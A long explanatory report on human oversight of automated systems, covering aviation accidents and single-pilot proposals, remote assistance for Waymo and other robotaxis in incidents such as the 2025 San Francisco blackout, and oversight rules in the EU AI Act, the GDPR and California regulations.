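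The design of the aircraft made the situation harder to understand. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell too low for the computers to treat it as valid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back. The two sidesticks also move independently, so the pilot monitoring could not feel that his colleague was pulling back. On a Boeing, the linked control columns would have moved together.

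The captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected. He came back about a minute and a half later and had less than three minutes to understand a situation that had puzzled the two pilots who had watched it develop. Loss of situation awareness usually slows people's reactions. The pilot flying reacted within seconds, but this did not help because he had misunderstood the situation.

After the accident, regulators and airlines put more emphasis on training pilots to fly by hand at high altitude and to recover from stalls. This training addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge had described in 1983, but it only partly addresses the confusion, because crews in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong.

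### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The autopilot flew the aircraft down for about ten minutes until it crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA concluded that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately. He had a severe mental illness, which he had hidden from his employer.

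The captain probably realised that something was wrong soon after he was locked out. He had several minutes to act and lacked only access to the controls. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the hijackings of September 2001, and a pilot inside could use a switch to refuse entry even to a colleague with the emergency code. Air traffic controllers called repeatedly but could not steer the aircraft.

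The co-pilot had full control of the aircraft but lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. The safeguards that could have helped would all have taken some power away from the person at the controls. A second person in the cockpit might have opened the door. Software might have blocked the descent into terrain. Controllers on the ground might have taken over the aircraft, but an attacker could also use the link that let them do it.

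Within days, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, one of whom could be a cabin attendant. In 2016 it let airlines decide whether to continue this practice after assessing the risks, partly because opening the cockpit door more often creates risks of its own.

### Machines that step in for the pilot

Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which can take control from the pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of time to pull up, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control. The pilot may have lost consciousness in a hard turn, which drains blood from the brain, or may be concentrating on a target. The Air Force credits the system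 with saving more than ten pilots.

This reverses the arrangement in an airliner's cruise. The pilot acts by default, and the machine steps in if nobody corrects a dangerous course. The pilot can still override the recovery. The system's designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions. The system therefore waits until nearly the last moment, when almost no pilot who is awake and aware would still be heading for the ground. Intervening earlier would be safer in a single case, but it would interrupt deliberate low flying, and pilots might switch the system off, as Herrmann's lorry drivers do with their brake assistant.

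Small civil aircraft have a similar system for when a pilot collapses. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, introduced Autoland in 2019. A passenger, even one who can't fly, can start it with a button, or it can start itself when the pilot seems unable to respond. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops on the runway. More than 1,700 aircraft now carry it, according to King Air Magazine.

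Autoland landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver on 20 December 2025, which Garmin said was the system's first use in a real emergency (ABC News, 2025). *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes Garmin's confirmation of the emergency activation and the landing. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (ABC News, 2025) reports that the aircraft carried two pilots and no passengers. It also reports that the Federal Aviation Administration confirmed that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and that Autoland had been activated.

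Early accounts gave the wrong reason for Autoland's activation. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* first reported that the pilot was incapacitated, then added an update describing the activation as a conscious decision by the crew. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the cabin rapidly lost pressure and that the two pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, which suggests the system had started by itself. In either case, the pilots seem to have been conscious and able to decide.

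The event is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft outside a test, but it doesn't show how well the system recognises a pilot who has passed out. It is also an example of a crew on the loop who chose not to intervene. Leaving Autoland in control was arguably sensible given the unexplained loss of pressure, though people would have questioned that choice if the pilots had died.

### Proposals for one pilot during cruise

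European rules require two pilots on any commercial flight in a jet or in an aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. On very long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns sleeping. Manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot flies alone for part of the cruise while the other rests. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. *Single-pilot operations*, with one pilot for the whole flight, would be a later and much larger step.

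Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of the first arrangement, which could have begun as early as 2027 or 2028. Airbus said it applied so that crews could organise their time in the cockpit better. According to a Politico report relayed in Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*, the airlines' reason was to save money. EASA's terms of reference for the work required a level of safety at least equal to today's.

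Pilots already fly alone at times. Under a practice called controlled rest, one pilot may sleep for up to 45 minutes during cruise and then has 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking the controls. The new proposal would extend the time alone to between two and two and a half hours. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) uses interviews, a large survey and two sets of experiments in A320 and A350 simulators to assess whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. The three worked for EASA as outside contractors, and the report expresses their view, not the agency's.

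The simulator results were mixed.

| What the researchers looked at | Result |
|---|---|
| Workload of the pilot flying alone | At or below a comfortable, busy pace; pilots reported boredom |
| Response to an engine fire | No difference in crew performance between one-pilot and normal segments |
| Performance of a pilot just woken | No measurable effect of sleep, but crews found it hard to work as a team again |
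| Medical emergency in the cabin | Pilots who recalled their colleague early had a lower workload |
| Choice of a diversion airport | One lone pilot chose wrongly at first; the crew corrected it after the second pilot returned |

These results alone would not be enough to reject the proposal. The engine fire experiment had few participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Rutten and colleagues relied more on three other problems.

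The first difficulty is noticing that the lone pilot is ill. In one simulation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect it. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors do not yet detect illness as well as a colleague, who can see somebody sweating or making odd inputs and ask what is wrong. Software that looks for illogical inputs is little use in cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time. Medical checks cannot predict more than half of such events.

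Waking up also takes time. Earlier studies suggest that grogginess can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery badly. Most participants in one experiment had difficulty keeping to a fixed waiting period meant to allow for this, and several thought it unrealistic in an emergency, particularly for a captain. The captain of Air France 447 had less than three minutes.

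Finally, nobody cross-checks a pilot who is alone. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no solution that covers the rest. They also noted that the pilot would have to stay strapped in for the whole proposed period alone, and healthy pilots average only a little over two hours between toilet visits, which is about the same length of time.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than finding that one pilot is less safe. The burden of proof lay with the manufacturers, but the researchers repeatedly note that these companies had not provided details of the systems meant to support the crew. Without those details, the researchers could not estimate how well the systems would work.

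In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 and said it would first assess advanced cockpit technology (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency will need more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the research as completed and the rulemaking on "smart cockpits" as on hold.

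### The pilots' unions

Pilots' unions want two pilots in the cockpit throughout the flight. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the UN's aviation body that automation can add to the safety of two pilots but "cannot compensate for the only one remaining pilot in the flight deck". Its main concerns were workload, uncaught errors, incapacitation, fatigue and security. The German union Vereinigung Cockpit rejects a one-person cockpit in any phase of flight, according to Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*. It also opposes moving the second pilot to a ground station, because of signal delay, the risk of hacking and the loss of teamwork.

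The unions have an interest in the outcome because fewer pilots per flight would mean fewer jobs. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions across Europe, also campaigns on employment terms. Reuters' *Pilot union plans to call on European regulators to close labor loophole* describes the association's effort to stop airlines from hiring crews through outside agencies. But manufacturers want to sell aircraft and airlines want to save on wages, so everyone in the dispute except the researchers and the regulator stands to gain or lose money.

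The number of jobs at stake is unclear. Manufacturers want to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, but Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on how long pilots may work, and they found no sign of plans to do so. If they are right, fewer jobs are at risk than the unions fear, and airlines would also save less than they hope.

Independent evidence supports the unions' case fairly well. The contractors, who had no pilots' jobs to protect, agreed with them about incapacitation and cross-checking. The Germanwings crash bears out their concern about security, because the proposal would regularly leave one person alone at the controls for two hours. Air France 447 helps their case less, since two pilots sat side by side and neither corrected the error.

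Both sides can cite pilot fatigue. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 76.8 per cent of about 7,200 pilots had experienced at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it. Even at half that rate, microsleeps would be common, and a lone pilot who nods off has nobody beside her to notice. Manufacturers can reply that tired crews need the longer rest their proposal would allow, but Rutten and colleagues could not determine whether the proposal would leave pilots better rested.

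The unions overreach when they treat the research as settling the matter. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* carries a statement that calls the research "clear validation" of pilots' concerns, though it concedes that this is "not a final verdict". The research supports keeping two pilots given the technology the contractors could examine. It doesn't support IFALPA's broader claim that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot, because nobody has yet tested an airliner designed for a single pilot. Manufacturers could start by publishing how their systems would detect a sick pilot and check a healthy one's decisions, then let independent researchers test those systems with many more crews.

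## Remote staff who help driverless taxis

Nobody at Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, watches a particular car for a whole trip. When a Waymo taxi meets something it can't interpret, it sends a question to a remote worker, who may be in Michigan or the Philippines. The worker replies, and the car's software continues driving. This is called *remote assistance*. In *remote driving*, the remote worker controls the steering, brakes and accelerator.

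### How a taxi asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones. The car can't determine which lane they close, so it sends a question to a remote agent. The agent sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional model of what the car perceives, and can rewind the video. She can answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for it to evaluate.

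The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for a remote worker's advice, and may resolve the problem before she replies. When her advice arrives, the car checks it against what its sensors currently show, and can delay or reject it. In one example from Waymo, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. If the car stops and can't get going again, roadside staff may have to retrieve it.

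In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Their replies describe broadly similar systems. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that Aurora's driverless lorries act on advice from remote staff only if they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody replies, the lorry should take a safe action by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

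Waymo told Markey in a letter that agents take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer a request for advice. The agent then returns to a pool and waits for a question from another car. Waymo does not expect agents to prevent collisions, which makes sense because a few seconds is too long when a child runs into the road, as happened in Santa Monica.

### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets its remote staff drive. According to Tesla's letter, they may take direct control as a last resort. They can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. This lets Tesla move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a rescuer. The staff can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, restart its systems or change its destination.

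The speed cap makes latency easier to tolerate. With a delay of 0.3 seconds each way, a car at 10 mph travels about 2.7 metres further before it responds, while a car at 50 km/h travels more than 8 metres further.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

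A company that rules out remote driving loses one way to clear a blocked street, but it also removes a target for attackers. Aurora argues in its letter that an intruder can't remotely operate a lorry's steering or brakes if the lorry has no remote controls for them.

### When the agent is in the loop

The companies are right that their agents don't drive, but an agent who doesn't drive can still be in the loop. Motional's letter describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends the agent a plan, which she can approve or replace. If the car waits for her answer, then whatever Motional calls the service, she is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense and so in the loop for that decision.

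When a car asks for confirmation but will proceed without it, the remote agent can at most stop the car. Waymo's cars seem to proceed without a reply in some cases and wait for one in others. They often settle a question before anyone replies, but in San Francisco some stood in junctions waiting.

*Fleet response* describes Waymo's software as always in control of the vehicle. The software does control the steering and brakes, but while a car is waiting for permission to cross a junction, a person controls whether it moves.

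The agent is in practice out of the loop for the rest of the trip. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the company's agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. Tesla's staff can't connect to a car whenever they like, because software assigns them to one. Zoox says in its letter that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request.

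A company may still be able to intervene in its fleet as a whole. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo directed its cars in the area to pull over and park. Someone at the company was therefore on the loop for the whole service, on a timescale of minutes or hours, though not for any particular car.

### Senator Markey's findings

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office in March 2026, reports that none of the seven companies would say how often remote staff help their vehicles. The companies also gave uneven information about latency. The table combines this information with what the companies wrote in their letters about moving a vehicle directly.

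| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case | Can remote staff move the vehicle themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US staff), 250 ms (overseas staff) | Not reported | Only the 2 mph tool |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not reported | No |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms | No |
| Aurora | Not reported | Not reported | No |
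| Tesla | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, up to 10 mph |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. Oddly, Tesla gave no latency figure, although it has the most reason to measure it. The delay probably matters less for the other companies. Using an overseas agent adds a tenth of a second each way to a Waymo exchange that takes several seconds, and the agent spends most of that time looking at the scene and deciding.

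The companies gave various reasons for withholding how often staff help. May Mobility said the numbers could mislead because companies don't count these sessions in a standard way. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and added that the raw number of requests isn't very informative, since its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. Both arguments have some merit, but the companies could publish a narrower figure, such as how often a car is stopped in a traffic lane for more than a minute while it waits for remote staff. Cities need this information most, and it would be hard to misread.

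In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is too few people to drive the taxis remotely, but they could still answer many requests. If each request took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer 8,400 an hour, or about three and a half for every ride Waymo gave. The real number is presumably much lower.

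Senator Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. He also plans a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications, latency and reporting. The reporting standard seems the most useful, because without it nobody outside the companies can judge whether the others are needed.

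### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Fortune reports that some Waymo taxis stopped at dark signals with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve around them. A resident of the Mission District saw five of the taxis crowding the junction outside his flat. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

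According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car may also request confirmation from an agent that it can go. Waymo had set up these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and requests for confirmation spiked, creating a backlog. The late answers added to the congestion.

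GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли* summarises a Fast Company investigation that drew on hundreds of pages of city records. Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to remove about 60 of the cars by hand. One taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a fire crew heading to the burning substation by several minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone.

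### How a backlog grows

A simple calculation shows how quickly remote staff can fall behind. Suppose the cars send 14,000 requests an hour and each takes an agent 30 seconds. Both numbers are assumptions, since Waymo has published neither. One agent can answer 120 requests an hour, so it would take 117 agents to keep up. With 70 agents, the number Waymo gave two months after the blackout, the arithmetic is:

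requests arriving: 14,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 233 a minute

requests answered: 70 × 2 = 140 a minute

growth of the backlog: 233 − 140 ≈ 93 a minute

After ten minutes, about 930 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait almost seven minutes. After an hour, the backlog is 5,600 cars and the wait is 40 minutes. If requests then drop to 70 a minute, half of what the staff can handle, clearing the queue takes another 80 minutes. Each stationary car blocks the street while it waits, so traffic can stay jammed well after the surge in requests ends.

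The calculation leaves out two things that happen in practice. Some cars resolve their own questions and leave the queue, and a car stuck behind another stopped car may add a question of its own.

The assumed rate is also almost certainly far too high for San Francisco. If Waymo's cars had asked for help at every one of 7,000 dark signals over five hours, they would have made 1,400 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, a dozen agents could have answered them. Occupying all 70 agents would have required each request to take three minutes. So either the requests came in a much shorter period, or they took far longer than usual, or only some of the agents were available. Waymo's agents were also helping cars in other cities. Hiring more agents might therefore not have been enough.

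### What went wrong, and Waymo's remedy

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

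In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several possible causes. The outage might have cut the wireless link, the cars might have rejected agents' suggestions, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. A poor method of sorting and assigning requests can cause much longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Poor queue management best fits Waymo's later account of a backlog and the low number of requests that 7,000 crossings would produce.

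Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, somebody has to work out which car must move first, and a system that handles each car's request separately may be unable to do that.

Smith also questions Waymo's classification of its system as SAE level 4. He argues that if a car simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, level 3 may be the better description. He has spent four years pressing for a minimum standard for what counts as a safe state. He seems right to want one, because without it a company can claim level 4 for a car that stops anywhere.

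Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about local power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures. According to Blasting News (2026), Waymo later said that it had increased its capacity to bring in extra staff in a crisis, but it gave no numbers.

The software change should reduce the queue because it takes the agent out of the loop for most dark signals. But then nobody checks the car's judgement at those signals, even when it is wrong. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions with dark signals, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may drive off when an officer wants it to wait. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 partly because of how its cars handle manually controlled junctions.

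Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer taxis available if they are overloaded, a safeguard Waymo might have used. This is close to what Koopman recommended, but it works only if the company reduces the fleet before the cars are stuck.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, says that the taxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the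 stop arms were still out.

Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the taxi did, so the agent's mistake was not a strange one. But the taxi had stopped correctly, and it would at least have stayed stopped longer if the agent had answered correctly or not at all.

The companies had all assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This assurance is more plausible when an agent proposes a path than when an agent answers a question the car couldn't settle itself. If an agent proposes a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. The Austin taxi sent its question about the bus because it could not confidently identify what was in front of it, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply.

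Nobody has explained publicly why the agent said no. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, which could encourage hasty answers, but there is no evidence that it did here. The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Markey objects to this, and Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department to investigate. Markey's office cited the Austin case and asked whether the agent held a US licence and whether latency was to blame. But the agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's latency is lower, and the bus and the taxi were both stationary.

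Employing only Americans would therefore not have prevented this error. But one case can't show that overseas agents are as accurate as American ones. Waymo would have to publish error rates for each centre to allow that comparison.

A software update has not clearly solved the problem either. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to stop them from passing school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

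### Cars that don't ask

Remote assistance depends on the car detecting that it needs help. In May 2026 several Waymo taxis drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo recalled its whole fleet. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that the recall notice listed the cars' failure to recognise the construction zone as one possible cause. If so, nothing would have prompted them to request help.

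It happened again that autumn, after the company had updated its software. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. On Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another taxi tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Officers had to block its path with their cruisers, and the patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

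On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company could show it had fixed the problem. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other cities too. A supervisor watching the car on Interstate 280 might have seen the flashing lights and stopped it. Waymo's agents respond to requests from the cars, so they couldn't have done this unless the car contacted them. With one person for every 43 cars, they also couldn't watch every car. Waymo would need many times its present staff to put someone on the loop for each car on a freeway.

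### Police officers and firefighters as roadside staff

When neither the software nor a remote agent can move a car, someone has to go to the car. Waymo has its own roadside team and uses local towing firms, but police officers and firefighters often get there first. Blasting News describes at least six emergencies in which they had to move a Waymo taxi. In August 2025, a Waymo taxi got stuck in slow traffic around a fire beside Interstate 280 in Redwood City, and remote agents couldn't get it through. About half an hour after the call for help, the highway patrol drove it to a car park.

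A more serious case followed a mass shooting that killed three people in Austin on 1 March 2026. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a taxi picking up a passenger near the scene blocked an ambulance. Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* adds that the ambulance had to take another route and that a police officer drove the taxi into a garage. Over about the next twenty minutes, firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars in the emergency corridor.

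The remote agents could not drive the taxi, but the officer could because it had a steering wheel. Zoox's taxis don't have one, so a rescuer would need the company's help or a tow truck to move the vehicle.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, told a hearing on 2 March that rescuers were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance, and that this could not go on. Waymo says it has trained more than 30,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. The training helps, but it also shifts more of the work to them. Waymo would not say how often emergency workers have had to step in. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that each delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve, according to GSMinfo. Officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty taxi to make it call for support. California now requires companies to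 answer emergency crews within 30 seconds.

Remote staff also have to deal with passengers who fall asleep. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who fell asleep on a six-minute ride home from a party. A Waymo agent tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called the emergency services. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip had ended. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there.

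The agents are probably right to call. Through a camera, a drunk passenger and one who has had a stroke can look much the same, and ambulance crews have to assume the worst. A taxi driver would shake the passenger's shoulder and usually find out within seconds. Waymo could send its own roadside staff to check first, but waiting for them would delay treatment if the passenger were ill.

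## Laws that require a way to intervene

California requires driverless-car companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, but most laws on the subject require only that somebody be able to intervene, without setting a time limit. The laws also differ on who that person should be. Some give the job to a company employee, while California also gives powers to firefighters at the scene.

### The EU AI Act

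The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, scores borrowers or keeps a gas network safe. Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system, its *provider*, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The organisation that uses it, its *deployer*, must assign people to do so.

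According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the design must enable these people to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
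- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The first three abilities mostly concern knowledge and the last two concern power over the outcome, so the list covers two of the four conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article mentions fatigue, boredom or bonuses that discourage people from intervening, though a court might interpret "support" to cover some of these.

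The words "in a safe state" matter because cutting the power can be dangerous. If an engineer stops leak-detection software while it is closing a set of valves, some may be left open and others shut. Under Article 14, the provider has to work out beforehand which positions are safe and make sure the valves end up in them when the software is stopped. But the last item on the list is worded "intervene *or* interrupt", so a provider could argue that a stop button is enough, even where an overseer would need finer control.

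Article 14 requires a human on the loop. Like the US directive on autonomous weapons, it requires a way to stop the system but not approval for each action. Baum and Laux read it the same way. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, which puts both of them in the loop. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm, if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

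The article sets no time limit. It requires only that oversight suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, which is understandable in a law that covers both recruitment software and gas networks. Under Article 26, deployers who have reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities "without undue delay". *Chapter XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the maximum fine for breaches by providers and deployers at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

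### Later dates and an exemption for vehicles

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive fields, including hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Lawmakers said they delayed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so companies will have to comply even if the standards are late again.

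Article 14 will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for as long as it makes no significant changes to the design.

Article 14 also won't apply directly to driverless taxis or airliners, because the laws on vehicles and civil aviation are on a separate list of EU safety laws. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products covered by that list, and Article 14 is not among them. This holds even though most driving software would at first glance seem to count as high-risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) observes. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into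 account when it writes new rules under those laws, so something like Article 14 may apply to taxis later. The Omnibus also moved machinery onto the list, so Article 14 won't apply directly to many factory robots either.

The best-known European rule on human oversight will cover software that manages a city's traffic lights if the software is meant to keep people safe, but it will not cover driverless cars.

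### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A loan refusal by a bank's software probably counts if nobody at the bank looks at the application.

Baum and Laux think the most natural reading of the wording requires a human in the loop, since a decision is no longer solely automated once a person has to contribute to it. They consider this requirement weaker than Article 14's. A bank could satisfy the wording by paying someone to click "approve" on every refusal, whereas Article 14 requires that an overseer could actually correct the system.

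The rule has exceptions. A company may let software alone decide if a contract requires it, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law permits it. In the first two cases, the applicant can demand human intervention, present her case and contest the result. The bank employee who then reviews the refusal isn't in the loop, because the software has already decided. In Baum and Laux's terms, the employee is closer to an asynchronous reviewer, but can reverse the decision under review.

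The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond to such a request, and up to three in complex cases. That may be tolerable for a loan decision but would be too slow in an emergency. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which exceeds the maximum for a breach of Article 14.

A company also can't necessarily avoid the rule by separating the scoring from the final decision. In the SCHUFA case, which concerned a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The lender's employee who formally decides may therefore come too late in the process to count as the human that Article 22 requires.

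### California

The California Legislature (2024) passed Assembly Bill 1777 after public safety officials in San Francisco complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of emergency crews. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the cars, wrote the details into regulations that it adopted on 28 April 2026.

Since 1 July 2026, each company has had to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that staff must answer within 30 seconds and have situational awareness of the vehicle. During the San Francisco blackout, one emergency call to Waymo stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Cars must also have a two-way voice link that lets a firefighter beside the car reach the same staff within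 30 seconds.

California's geofencing rules let a local emergency official mark out an area on a digital map and close it to driverless cars. Within two minutes of the official's message, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This deadline covers only the instruction, because the statute, as quoted in the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, requires a company to "issue direction to its fleet". The cars then need time to drive out. A taxi half a mile from the boundary that averages 15 mph would take another two minutes, and one stuck in traffic could take far longer.

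The manual override is the most direct of the new powers. A company must tell emergency crews how to immobilise a car that has an override system, and how to drive it or otherwise move it out of the way. According to the State Assembly's account, some of these duties apply only to cars with such a system, which may exclude taxis without a steering wheel.

All of these measures give power to people outside the company. Until recently, a fire captain could do little about an empty taxi in the path of her fire engine, and the remote agent who could influence the taxi often didn't know about the fire. The telephone line and the voice link let the captain tell the agent where the engine has to go. The geofencing message goes further, because the company has to comply whether or not its own staff think there is an emergency. After the Austin shooting, such a message might have kept most of the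 later Waymo cars out of the emergency corridor.

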